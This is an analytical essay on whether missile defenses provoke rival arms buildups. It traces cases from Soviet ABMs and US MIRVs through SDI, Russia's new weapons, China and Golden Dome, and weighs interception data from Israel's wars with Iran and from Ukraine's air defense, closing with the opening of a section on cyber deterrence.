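The case against defending cities rests partly on McNamara's forecast that a threatened rival will build more weapons until it can retaliate again. At least four times since the 1960s, rivals have faced a new missile defense or serious plans for one, and each time they developed weapons that could get past it. It is harder to tell whether the defense was the reason, because governments also want such weapons for other purposes and can use a rival's defense as an excuse to build them.

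### Soviet interceptors and American MIRVs

The best-known response to missile defenses is the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), one of several warheads that share a missile but fly to different targets. The United States put MIRVs on its Minuteman III missiles in 1970 and on submarine-launched missiles in 1971, after the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow.

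According to John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, planners first wanted missiles with several warheads, known as MIRVs, because in 1961 and 1962 they had more Soviet targets on their list than Minuteman missiles to hit them with. They found only afterward that the same warheads could also defeat a missile defense. When a senator suggested to Melvin Laird that MIRVs were a response to the Moscow defense system, Laird answered that the government had started funding them before it knew the system existed. *The Origin of MIRV*, a case study that quotes both men, concludes that the wish to cover more targets drove the program.

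The Soviet missile defense helped McNamara argue for MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs wanted an American missile defense and many more missiles, and he opposed both. He could use MIRVs to show that a missile defense would fail and to add warheads without adding missiles.

Krepon's *Why MIRV?* documents how officials later contradicted one another about the purpose of MIRVs. Albert Wohlstetter told senators in 1969 that MIRVs were a reaction to "dispersed, vulnerable targets." In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger testified that the United States would not deploy them if the Soviet Union had no missile defense. By then the ABM Treaty had limited Soviet defenses to a level that could not stop a large attack, yet the United States kept its MIRVs. If the Moscow interceptors had been the main reason for MIRVs, the treaty should have made MIRVs much easier to give up.

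The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in 1975, when it had no large American defense to overcome. *MIRV* (1976), an American history of the technology, starts with the question of why Soviet leaders thought MIRVs were worth the money. In an account reviewed by South Asian Voices, Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the American MIRVs put pressure on the Soviet Union to copy them.

The Moscow system probably influenced the size of the American arsenal more than it influenced the invention of MIRVs. In the 1960s, Pentagon planners prepared for a "greater than expected" threat, meaning a Soviet defense better than even the highest intelligence estimates. By the end of the decade, American forces could destroy 50 percent of the Soviet population and 80 percent of Soviet industry, according to *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025).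 The Pentagon had decided that destroying 20 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry would be enough to deter an attack.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and Soviet plans

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research program on shooting down Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Soviet leaders accused the United States of trying to block their retaliation after an American first strike. The papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defense industry, make it possible to compare such public statements with what the government did. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* uses them to reconstruct the Soviet response.

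In July 1985 the Soviet government approved two large research programs on missile defenses and antisatellite weapons. Many of the projects in them predated SDI, although the programs looked like a counterpart to it. Skif, an antisatellite laser, dated from 1976. One program included the Mir space station, probably because its managers hoped that an "anti-SDI" label would protect their funding. A separate project, the aircraft-launched Kontakt missile, was a reaction to a similar American antisatellite weapon rather than to SDI. The government ordered it two weeks after the American weapon's second test.

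In 1987 the Soviet government approved countermeasures aimed more directly at SDI. Engineers studied engines that would burn out sooner, decoys, gliding warheads, and missiles that would rotate so that a laser could not heat one spot. They also considered fitting a heavy missile with eight second stages, which would give the defender many more targets early in the flight. Soviet estimates were that 70 to 75 percent of the warheads on such a missile would get past orbiting interceptors, compared with 13 to 16 percent for a version with more modest improvements.

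The Soviet Union deployed none of these countermeasures. It kept them as contingency plans in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000, so the Soviets had time to wait. A defense that AI engineers could develop in a few years would give a rival much less time.

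At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet negotiators offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew the offer when the United States refused to limit SDI. A year later, more confident in their countermeasures, the Soviets dropped their demand for limits on SDI and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. Podvig concludes that SDI made disarmament harder and did not discourage Soviet investment in missiles. He also finds no evidence for the popular claim that competing with SDI significantly strained the Soviet economy, since most of the Soviet projects were old or existed only on paper.

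This supports part of McNamara's forecast. The Soviet Union prepared to restore its ability to retaliate, but it did not have to build anything until an American missile defense was nearly ready.

### The end of the ABM Treaty and Putin's new weapons

In March 2018, Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons and described them as a response to America's 2002 withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. They included Avangard, a glider that separates from its missile and maneuvers toward its target at hypersonic speed; Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor; and Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo with a very long range. In October 2025, Putin announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon within three days of each other (Facini and Stewart, 2025, *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition*).

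Avangard's design is much older than the American withdrawal. It descends from Albatros, a gliding warhead that Soviet designers proposed in 1987 as a way around SDI and flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to the new American defenses. Stefanovich writes in *The Indispensable Link* that the withdrawal gave the project a substantial push. Russia deployed Avangard in 2019. Putin's explanation can still be true despite the design's age, because Soviet planners had prepared their countermeasures partly in case the United States left the treaty, which it did in 2002.

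The small size of the American defense is a better reason to doubt that explanation. The 44 American interceptors could engage about 11 warheads, while Russia has about 1,800 deployed. Russia's defense minister, Sergey Shoigu, said in 2018 that the American "umbrella" was "full of holes." A government that believed this had no urgent need for a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Facini and Stewart write that Russia "explicitly — if not legitimately" justified the weapons by pointing to American defenses.

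Even so, their design suggests that defenses mattered. A torpedo takes far longer to cross an ocean than a ballistic missile, so its main advantage is that interceptors in space cannot hit it. Stefanovich explains that Russian officials also worry less about today's interceptors than about what might follow. They fear that the United States could destroy most of their missiles in a first strike and use a future defense against the rest. No treaty has limited such defenses since 2002.

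For more than two decades after the withdrawal, Russia responded mainly by developing new kinds of weapons rather than expanding its arsenal. The 2010 New START treaty limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces, and its preamble recognized that offensive and defensive weapons affect each other. The treaty expired in February 2026, so Russia could now respond to an American shield in the simplest way, by putting more warheads on its existing missiles.

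The expiry also makes Russia's motives harder to judge. If Russia adds warheads, it might be preparing for Golden Dome, matching American additions or just using its new freedom. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits when it has just over 600 warheads and Russia and the United States have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). On November 19, 2026, the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention missile defense.

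### China before and after Golden Dome

Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton wrote in *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that China had tripled its arsenal since 2020. In 2021 China also tested a system for delivering a warhead from orbit, which could approach the United States from a direction that U.S. radars don't cover well. Trump did not order Golden Dome until January 2025, so the project cannot have caused either development.

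Earlier American missile defenses may have prompted rivals to respond. China objected strongly when the United States decided in 2016 to send a missile defense system to South Korea. The Pentagon's 2022 report on the Chinese military, which Sankaran quotes, said that Chinese leaders feared a breakthrough that "negates Beijing's ballistic missile arsenal."

A thin shield gave China much more reason to worry than it gave Russia. If China had about 200 warheads in 2020 and a first strike had destroyed 90 percent of them, about 20 would have been left. American interceptors could have engaged 11 of those, assuming China used no decoys. If a strike destroyed the same share of today's force of about 620 warheads, about 62 would be left, and about 50 of them would face no interceptor.

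That calculation shows that American defenses could have caused a buildup, but not that they did. China might also want more warheads to discourage the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan, or because its leaders think a great power should have them. Its roughly 320 new missile silos give an attacker more targets to destroy but don't help warheads get past interceptors, which suggests that China is at least as worried about losing its missiles on the ground as about having them intercepted.

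### What Chinese researchers write about American AI

Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese military studies and reported in November 2026 that the researchers fear American AI could make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the findings. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. The two may have reasons to exaggerate the threat, but their prediction shows what some of China's military experts are preparing for.

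These fears are mostly about finding missiles, not intercepting them. A truck-mounted missile is safe only if it moves before an attacker can find and strike it, so any time AI saves the attacker makes the missile more vulnerable. Russian analysts also worry about both. Stefanovich thinks machine learning might greatly improve the radars and other sensors that guide interceptors. He also expects AI to help satellites watch the bases and patrol areas of mobile missiles around the clock.

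Detection and interception call for different responses. A state that fears its missiles will be found can move them more often, send more submarines to sea or blind satellites, as Russia's Peresvet laser appears designed to do. To get past interceptors, it can add decoys and gliding warheads, and China is testing AI to help its missiles dodge defenses. Extra warheads help against both dangers, so one cannot tell from China's growing warhead count which one its leaders have in mind. If they are mainly worried about American satellites and AI, giving up Golden Dome might not stop the growth.

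### Why a weak defense can provoke a strong reaction

American experts who consider Golden Dome unworkable still expect rivals to respond to it. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals react to what a defense might eventually do as well as to what it can do now. A program that has a budget of hundreds of billions of dollars and aims to stop every missile will alarm them even if its first interceptors work badly.

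Because weapons take so long to build, it is reasonable for a state to prepare for a stronger shield than its rival has now. Suppose a state expects 100 of its warheads to survive a first strike and wants 50 to reach their targets. If its rival's shield can stop 10, the state already has more than enough. But new missiles and submarines can take a decade to build, so its planners have to guess how many warheads the shield could stop by then. If they think it might stop 80, they will want 130 surviving warheads. If the shield never improves, 120 of those would get through, compared with 100 if the rival had never built a shield.

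Rivals also have reason to distrust assurances about what a defense cannot do. American officials once dismissed Russian worries about the SM-3, a ship-based interceptor, by saying it could not intercept long-range missiles. In 2020 a newer version destroyed a mock long-range missile, although the target carried none of the decoys and other countermeasures that modern Russian missiles have. Sankaran notes that the United States could soon have as many as 50 ships able to carry such interceptors. Better AI could improve a defense without new ships or launchers, which would make assurances even harder to believe.

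However, worst-case planning is hard to disprove as an explanation because it can justify almost any buildup. It is also not inevitable. The Soviet Union faced a far more ambitious American plan in the 1980s than Russia did in 2002, yet it never deployed the missile countermeasures it had planned, while Russia put Avangard into service. One likely reason is that the ABM Treaty, which limited deployment and required six months' notice of withdrawal, was still in force in the 1980s. A weak defense with no limits on its growth may therefore alarm a rival more than an ambitious one that a treaty restricts to research.

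### Were Russia and China expanding anyway?

Russia and China have condemned Golden Dome. China says the system will turn "space into a war zone," and Russia calls it a "very destabilizing initiative." In a joint statement, they accused the United States of refusing to recognize the "inseparable relationship" between offensive and defensive weapons.

Tom Karako, who directs the missile defense project at CSIS, dismisses the statement as propaganda. In CSIS's *Golden Dome and Strategic Stability* (2025), a recorded discussion, he argued that a shield against every missile isn't possible and predicted that the real system would be much more limited and would be stabilizing. His colleague Heather Williams said that Russia and China had been building up for at least a decade while the United States had not, with China's arsenal growing by about 20 percent a year. But she would not say whether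 Golden Dome was destabilizing, because the government had released too little information.

The timing supports them on Golden Dome, but it is weaker evidence about missile defense in general, because the decade of expansion that Williams described began well after the United States left the ABM Treaty. A government already expanding its arsenal for other reasons may also expand it faster when it expects a missile shield.

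Karako also sees a double standard, since Russia and China have extensive air and missile defenses that few people call destabilizing. Swope and Dalton describe these as "their own Golden Domes." Russia still has interceptors around Moscow and is reportedly developing the S-550, a mobile system that could stop long-range missiles. These programs weaken Russia's claim to object to defenses on principle, but its fear of American defenses may still be sincere. A state can want defenses for itself and fear its rival's, as the United States did in the 1960s.

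The American response to Russia's defenses counts against the prediction that missile defenses cause arms races. Russia has modernized the system that protects Moscow, and the United States has not enlarged its arsenal to compensate. The most likely explanation is that a local defense matters little to a country with about 1,800 deployed warheads. If so, a defense provokes a buildup mainly when it could plausibly stop a large share of the rival's retaliation.

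Swope and Dalton accept that China and Russia may build weapons to counter Golden Dome, but they don't think this is a reason to abandon it. They point out that rivals also copied the tank and look for ways to defeat stealth aircraft, yet nobody concludes that the United States should give up stealth. The comparison leaves out that an extra nuclear warhead can destroy an American city if the shield fails, while a radar that detects a stealth bomber only makes the bomber less useful.

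### Telling a reaction from a pretext

The date when a government first funded a weapon can help establish whether the weapon was a reaction to missile defenses, as Laird's testimony about MIRVs showed. Analysts can also compare China's arsenal with forecasts made before Golden Dome. The Pentagon was already predicting about 1,000 warheads by 2030, so reaching that number would be little evidence of a reaction to Golden Dome. A sharp rise beyond it, especially in weapons that avoid space-based interceptors, would suggest one.

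Internal records are better evidence than speeches, but historians got the Soviet records only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Even those need careful reading, because the Soviet defense industry used SDI to win money for projects it already wanted. Until Chinese and Russian archives open, outsiders can watch which weapons get funded when budgets are tight. By 1990 the Soviet Union had dropped most of its exotic laser projects, while Albatros and two cheaper antisatellite weapons had reached flight tests.

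An offer to limit defenses would be a more direct test. Facini and Stewart propose that the United States offer to restrict its orbiting interceptors if Russia and China equally restrain the weapons that worry Washington. If Russia refused to give up Burevestnik and Poseidon in return for a limit that inspectors could verify, its claim that American defenses forced it to build them would be much harder to believe. China's refusal would be more ambiguous, since a limit on interceptors would not hide its missiles from American satellites.

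## What have air defenses changed for Israel and Ukraine?

No country has used a missile defense in a nuclear war, so the best evidence of how a working defense affects leaders' decisions comes from conventional wars. Iran has fired more than 1,500 ballistic missiles at Israel since April 2024, and Israeli and American crews have stopped most of those they shot at. Ukraine stops most of the thousands of drones that Russia sends at it every month, but very few of Russia's ballistic missiles. Israel's defenses probably made its leaders more willing to go to war with Iran, while Ukraine's have mainly reduced the damage from a war that Russia started.

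### Israel's layers

Iron Dome defends against short-range rockets like those Hamas fires from Gaza. Its radar tracks each rocket, and its computer predicts where the rocket will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the crew lets it fall. This keeps an attacker from using up interceptors with badly aimed rockets. It also raises the published success rates, which leave out the rockets that Israel ignored.

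Other systems handle missiles from Iran. Arrow 3 hits them above the atmosphere and David's Sling lower down, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026). Arrow 2, an older interceptor, covers the altitudes in between. The United States has added the land-based THAAD system and ship-based SM-3 interceptors.

Israel's layers of air defense work as one system. *Shielded by Fire* (Cicurel 2025) reports that in June 2025, Arrow's software combined data from every Israeli and American sensor and recommended which unit should fire at which missile, and in what order. Crews could also save interceptors by firing one, checking whether it hit, and firing another only if it missed, a method called shoot-look-shoot. The study was written for JINSA, a Washington think tank that favors close military ties with Israel.

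Better AI could improve this kind of software. The Israel Ministry of Defense reported in *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* (2025) that AI performed exceptionally in that war, but gave no figures for how many interceptions depended on it.

### What the interception rates measure

In the table below, the data on hits in 2024 come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025), those for June 2025 from Cicurel, and those for 2026 from The New Arab.

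| Attack | Ballistic missiles fired | Known hits | Reported interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 120 to 130 | about 9 | 99 percent, including drones and cruise missiles |
| October 2024 | about 200 | 44 or 45 | no precise official figure |
| June 2025 | 574 | 49 | 86 percent |
| February 28 to April 8, 2026 | about 650 | 39 by March 27 | 92 percent |

Bermant (2026) notes in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* that the 99 percent interception rate for April 2024 covers both missiles and drones, about 320 in total. More than half of them were slow drones. According to the BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*, about half of the ballistic missiles malfunctioned on their own. If so, the defenses faced only about 60 working ballistic missiles and stopped roughly 85 percent of them.

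In October 2024 Iran left out the drones and fired only ballistic missiles, most of them at the Nevatim airbase. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* estimates that just 10 percent failed this time, so about 180 reached Israel. By the Foreign Policy Research Institute's count, a quarter of those got through, including 32 at Nevatim, but officials told Cicurel there were about 100 hits on Israeli bases. Israel deliberately let some missiles land elsewhere so it could use its Arrow interceptors to protect radars and other key equipment. One missile hit a hardened shelter for F-35 fighters at Nevatim, but no aircraft was damaged.

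According to Binnie's *Israeli MoD says 86% of Iranian ballistic missiles were intercepted*, the 86 percent interception rate for June 2025 was the first precise figure Israel had released for its ballistic missile defenses. The ministry described it as the share of all missiles launched toward Israeli territory. Israeli officials told Cicurel that 532 missiles had threatened the country, so 86 percent would mean more than 450 interceptions, but Cicurel counted only 273. That is 85 percent of the 322 missiles that crews tried to stop. Most of the missiles they did not try to stop probably failed in flight or fell on open ground. The ministry's figure therefore seems to be the share of targeted missiles that crews intercepted.

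The 92 percent rate for 2026 also comes from the Israeli military. Federico Borsari, a defense expert quoted by The New Arab, said that the authorities had released only fragments of data, so outsiders could not assess the rate with confidence. Half of Iran's missiles in that war carried cluster warheads, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A missile can release these bombs before an interceptor reaches it, and cluster warheads accounted for 30 of the 39 known hits.

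The 2026 war killed 20 civilians and foreign nationals in Israel. Armstrong (2026) calculated that about 4.1 people died for every hundred Iranian missiles that arrived, compared with 5.1 the year before. The 2026 rate was still four to 40 times the rate for rockets fired at Israel in earlier conflicts in Gaza and Lebanon.

### Running out of interceptors

Israel does not publish how many interceptors it fires. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counted at least 34 Arrow 3 and 39 THAAD launches in a Jordanian photographer's videos from June 2025. American officials said their own forces fired more than 150 THAADs and about 80 SM-3s. Those THAADs were about a quarter of the American stock, and the United States was due to receive only 12 new ones that year.

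The 2026 war used up many more interceptors. US officials told the Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that American forces had fired far more high-end interceptors in Israel's defense than Israel had. According to figures relayed by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors, about half its stock, and over 100 ship-based interceptors, while Israel fired fewer than 100 Arrows and about 90 David's Sling interceptors.

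American bases and Gulf states relied heavily on Patriot, a shorter-range system. The think tank CSIS estimated that US forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of their 2,330 newest Patriot interceptors in 39 days, and that a replacement takes about three and a half years to arrive (Small Wars Journal). Sources who had seen classified Pentagon data told CNN that the data was close to CSIS's estimates, according to The Jerusalem Post. By July, after fighting resumed, the United States had fewer than 1,000 Patriot and about 250 THAAD interceptors left (CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*).

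Israel and the United States began to ration interceptors. Reports in late March described Israel saving its Arrows and relying more on David's Sling and even Iron Dome. The Yeshiva World's *MUNITIONS RUNNING LOW* cites an NBC News report that in July, American commanders applied a rule like Iron Dome's to their own bases, letting missiles and drones pass if they were off course.

Israel and the United States could not build interceptors fast enough, and this was a bigger problem than the cost. Cicurel estimates that the defense of Israel in June 2025 cost $2.9 billion to $4.3 billion, while Iran's missiles cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion. These ranges are too wide to show whether the defense passed Nitze's cost test. But the ministry estimated that the defense prevented more than $15 billion in property damage, so it was worth buying even if each interceptor cost more than the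 missile it destroyed. A rich country can afford to outspend its attacker for a long time if it can build interceptors fast enough. AI that sped up manufacturing might therefore have helped Israel and the United States more than AI that improved their aim.

### Did the shield restrain Israel or embolden it?

A defense can make restraint easier because a government that has suffered little damage is under less pressure to retaliate. Bermant gives two examples. During the 2012 conflict with Hamas, Iron Dome stopped enough rockets that Israel did not need to send its army into Gaza. After Iran's attack in April 2024, President Joe Biden reportedly told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win," and Israel struck only a few targets in Iran, the most important being an air defense radar near Isfahan. In October 2024, when many more missiles got through, Israel's retaliation was considerably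 larger.

The same protection can make leaders more willing to start a war by reducing the losses they expect. Bermant, writing in Foreign Policy in February 2026, argues that this happened when Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Israel had already destroyed Iran's best air defenses, so its aircraft could attack at little risk. Its leaders also trusted their own air defenses to keep casualties from Iran's retaliation manageable. Bermant concludes that reliable defenses can encourage escalation.

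Cicurel, who wants more missile defense, gives an account of June 2025 that supports part of this. Because the interception rate was high, Israeli leaders felt no urgent pressure at home to end the war quickly, and the air force had time to keep attacking nuclear sites, weapons depots and infrastructure as well as missile launchers. Later, as interceptors ran low and missiles kept landing, Israeli officials became eager to end the war.

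Bermant also warned that the United States was sending Patriot and THAAD batteries to the Middle East under the illusion that its allies were now safe from missiles. Less than three weeks later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The timing fits his argument but doesn't prove it, because a government that had already decided to attack would also send batteries first.

Israeli leaders may also have attacked in both wars because they expected their shield to become inadequate. Iran had about 2,500 missiles before June 2025 and planned to have 8,000 by 2027. By early 2026 it had rebuilt its stock to between 2,000 and 2,500, and Israel reportedly persuaded Washington that this justified new strikes, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of a Foreign Affairs article. In June 2025 about 9 percent of Iran's missiles hit a populated area, a base or infrastructure. At that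 rate, about 680 of 8,000 missiles would hit such targets, even if Israel never ran out of interceptors. This explanation is compatible with Bermant's, since the shield made war tolerable for the time being and Iran's growing arsenal gave Israel a reason not to wait.

The opposite case arose in July 2026, when interceptors were running short. After nearly two weeks of nightly exchanges with Iran, President Trump put aside plans for a dramatic escalation, partly for fear that Iran's response would use up the interceptors protecting American forces in the region, the New York Times reported. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had warned privately that large-scale fighting would reduce stocks to a dangerous level. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) also quotes a retired Israeli general, Eran Ortal, who cautions that nobody can know whether the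 shortage was decisive. But if leaders hold back when interceptors are scarce, a full stock probably makes them bolder. This is the best evidence for Bermant's view, because the supply of interceptors changed while the enemy and the American president stayed the same.

By contrast, Henry Obering, a former head of the US Missile Defense Agency, writes in *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (2026) that without missile defenses, hundreds or even thousands more people would have died in Israel, in the Gulf and on American ships. He is probably right about the war as it was fought. But his comparison holds only if the United States and Israel would have started the same war without those defenses. If they would have stayed out of it, the defenses may have led to more deaths overall, mostly of Iranians.

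### How Iran responded

Iran kept firing missiles even though most of them failed, which deterrence by denial should have discouraged, and it changed how it used them. In October 2024 it replaced a mixed attack with a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which gave Israel less warning and no time to reload its launchers. From June 18, 2025, after Israeli strikes had made big salvos impossible, it fired smaller waves more often, used heavier missiles and aimed more of them at cities. A larger share of these missiles hit. In 2026 it relied much more on cluster warheads, which it had already used in June 2025. It also attacked radars and communication links, which weakened American, Israeli and Gulf defenses, according to JINSA's *Why Israelis Are Still Running for Shelter*.

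Fox (2026) points out in *Five rounds with Iran in two years expose the gap* that Iran was still willing to fire first in June 2026. It launched 11 missiles at Israel. Heller (2026) of Israel's Channel 13 reported that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had more than 1,000 left that could reach the country.

*One Step Back, Two Steps Forward*, an article from Bates College, uses Israel's conflict with Iran and its allied armed groups as a case study in how missile defenses cause arms races. Its argument resembles McNamara's, and it recommends limited point defenses as a more stable alternative.

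Iran's plan for 8,000 missiles fits this pattern. It shows that an attacker will try to overwhelm a good defense, but it is weaker evidence that the defense caused the buildup. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so there was no mutual vulnerability for Israel's shield to upset. Iran had also relied on missiles for decades because its air force was weak, and it would have wanted more of them after Israel bombed it even if Israel had had no shield.

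Ghosh (2026) argues in *Everybody Wants to Rule the World* that missile defenses can reduce the risk of war if arms control agreements limit them, and that rivals modernize their weapons without such limits. Israel and Iran never agreed to limit missiles or interceptors, so their wars can't test the first claim. The Soviet Union's restraint while the ABM Treaty was in force is better evidence for it.

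### Ukraine's two very different defenses

Ukraine's success depends on which weapons Russia fires. In one week in late November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 percent of Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones and stopped 91 percent of its other long-range drones, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). From September to November, it stopped only about 8 percent of ballistic and hypersonic missiles.

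That last figure is partly an estimate, because Ukraine's air force reported 26 interceptions but not how many missiles Russia had launched. Frontline Data Lab, which works from public information, estimated that Russia had launched 331. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) attributes the low rate mainly to a shortage of Patriots. The Pentagon was delaying delivery of about 60 of them, including some that European countries had already paid for. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was getting 12 a month, about a quarter of what it had received under Biden.

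Drones are a different problem because Ukraine can make the weapons that stop them. Its interceptor drones typically cost a few thousand dollars each, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Pilots fly the interceptor drones into slow attack drones or detonate them nearby. Ukraine tested them in combat in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in 2026. By May they had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Ukraine's overall interception rate rose from 80.2 percent in December 2025 to 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The defense ministry credited both new systems and improvements to older ones.

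Some interceptor drones use AI to recognize a target and steer toward it in the last few seconds, which helps if jamming cuts the pilot's link. The published rates do not separate these from drones that a pilot steers all the way, so they can't show how much AI has contributed.

Russia soon got around the interceptors by using jet-powered drones, which many of Ukraine's interceptor drones were too slow to catch. It launched about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that got through began to rise. In the November week, 255 jet drones got through, compared with roughly 70 drones of other kinds. Harasym and colleagues criticize Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee Russia's shift to jet drones.

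Russia also mixes its weapons. In one attack that autumn it fired about 80 cruise missiles and 20 ballistic missiles, and it sends cheap decoys along with its attack drones. A mixed attack forces the defender to keep several kinds of interceptor ready in the same place and to decide quickly which to use. It also makes interception statistics harder to interpret. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) groups ordinary Shaheds, similar drones and decoys in a single category of 4,455, so the total doesn't show how many carried a serious explosive charge.

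### Did air defense change the war in Ukraine?

Bermant thinks that stronger missile defenses might have made Russia reconsider its invasion in 2022. This is possible, but Russia expected to win quickly on the ground, and interceptors would not have stopped its tanks. Since then, air defense does not seem to have changed Russia's aims. When Ukraine began stopping nine drones in ten, Russia built faster ones and kept attacking. In October 2026, a UN commission of inquiry described Russia's bombardment of Ukraine's power grid as a crime against humanity.

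Ukraine's freedom to strike back doesn't seem to depend on its air defenses either. In the autumn of 2026, its attacks reportedly cut Russian oil refining capacity by about 30 percent, according to Peter Dickinson of the Atlantic Council. During the same months, nearly all of Russia's ballistic missiles were getting through. A country already under daily attack has much less to lose by striking back than a country at peace has by starting a war, which may explain why the evidence that defenses embolden countries comes from Israel and the United States.

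The clearest effect of Ukraine's air defenses has been to reduce its losses. Without them, Ukraine would have lost many more people, factories and power stations, and might have found it harder to go on fighting. Russia has also had to pay for new drones to get past them. These effects are a strong argument for giving Ukraine more interceptors, and they show that a defense can be very useful without persuading the enemy to stop.

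### Which lessons apply to nuclear missiles?

The interception rates are the part of this record that applies least to defense against a nuclear attack. In June 2025, 49 of the 322 Iranian missiles that crews tried to stop got through. Iran's missile attacks in the war that month killed at least 31 people. If those 49 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, they would have destroyed every large city in Israel. Even a defense with a 92 percent chance of stopping each warhead would have only a 19 percent chance of stopping all 20 warheads in an attack. Intercontinental missiles are also faster than Iran's and can carry convincing decoys.

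Several of the methods that worked for Israel would also be of little use against a nuclear attack. Crews could ignore a nuclear missile only if it was heading for somewhere very remote. Hardened shelters can protect aircraft from conventional warheads that land nearby, but they work much less well against a nuclear explosion. Israel also had time to learn between attacks and bring in more American interceptors, whereas a large nuclear war could be over in hours.

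The need to protect the defenses themselves does apply to defense against a nuclear rival. Iran's attacks on radars illustrate Nitze's first test, that a defense must be able to survive. The United States has received only 13 THAAD radars, so each one it loses is hard to replace. A nuclear rival would have strong reason to attack the sensors of an American shield first.

Defenses against nuclear missiles may also embolden leaders, though less strongly. Israeli leaders knew that some missiles would get through, but they went to war because they expected bearable losses. No sane leader would accept 49 nuclear explosions, but a leader in a crisis might accept a small risk of one or two, especially if war seemed likely anyway. For leaders to be as tempted as Israel's were, a nuclear shield would have to be far better than Israel's, or a first strike would have to reduce the number of missiles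 it faced.

Israel's war with Iran in June 2025 showed how much a first strike can help missile defense. Iran had planned to respond with 500 to 1,000 ballistic missiles. Israeli attacks on its bases and commanders limited the immediate response to 100 drones, and the first large wave of missiles came 18 hours late. Israel cut the number of Iran's launchers from nearly 500 to about 100 by the end of the war. Many others were stuck in tunnels after aircraft sealed the entrances. None of Iran's salvos matched its October 2024 salvo, so Israel never had to intercept the attack that Iran had prepared.

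Strategists worry about this combination in nuclear war, but Israel had advantages that an attacker could not count on against a major nuclear power. Its aircraft and drones flew freely over Iran and hunted launchers for 12 days, and Iran still fired 574 missiles. The Foreign Policy Research Institute considers a similar campaign against China infeasible.

North Korea is more exposed. It has nuclear weapons, but it also keeps missiles in underground bases and has air defenses as bad as Iran's or worse. The institute expects its leaders to conclude from Iran's experience that they must move their launchers out early in a crisis and fire first.

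## Would a state with unhackable networks be free to attack others?

Missile interceptors cannot stop an enemy from disrupting a power grid it has already hacked. In February 2024, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The targets were not typical of ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

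The United States presumably has some access to Chinese networks too, so each country may be able to hurt the other through cyberattacks. In a 2010 book, Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake argued that the threat of retaliation should probably deter the United States from starting a large cyberwar, because it depends so heavily on its networks that retaliation could do it unusual harm.

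On this reasoning, a state that secured its own power grid, banks and communications would lose a reason for restraint. It could black out a rival's cities without expecting a blackout in return, much as a state with a missile shield could attack without expecting retaliation. But this is true only if the state can keep intruders out, fear of cyber retaliation restrains states today, and no other kind of retaliation would deter them instead.

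### Does fear of a cyber reply restrain anyone?

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye found the threat of retaliation less reliable against cyberattacks than against nuclear weapons. One reason is attribution, or working out who attacked. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but almost anyone can write or buy malicious code and send it through servers in several countries. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but American prosecutors later identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

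Nye thinks punishment is still possible despite this. Governments can combine evidence from networks with reports from spies, and an attacker never knows how much its victim has worked out.

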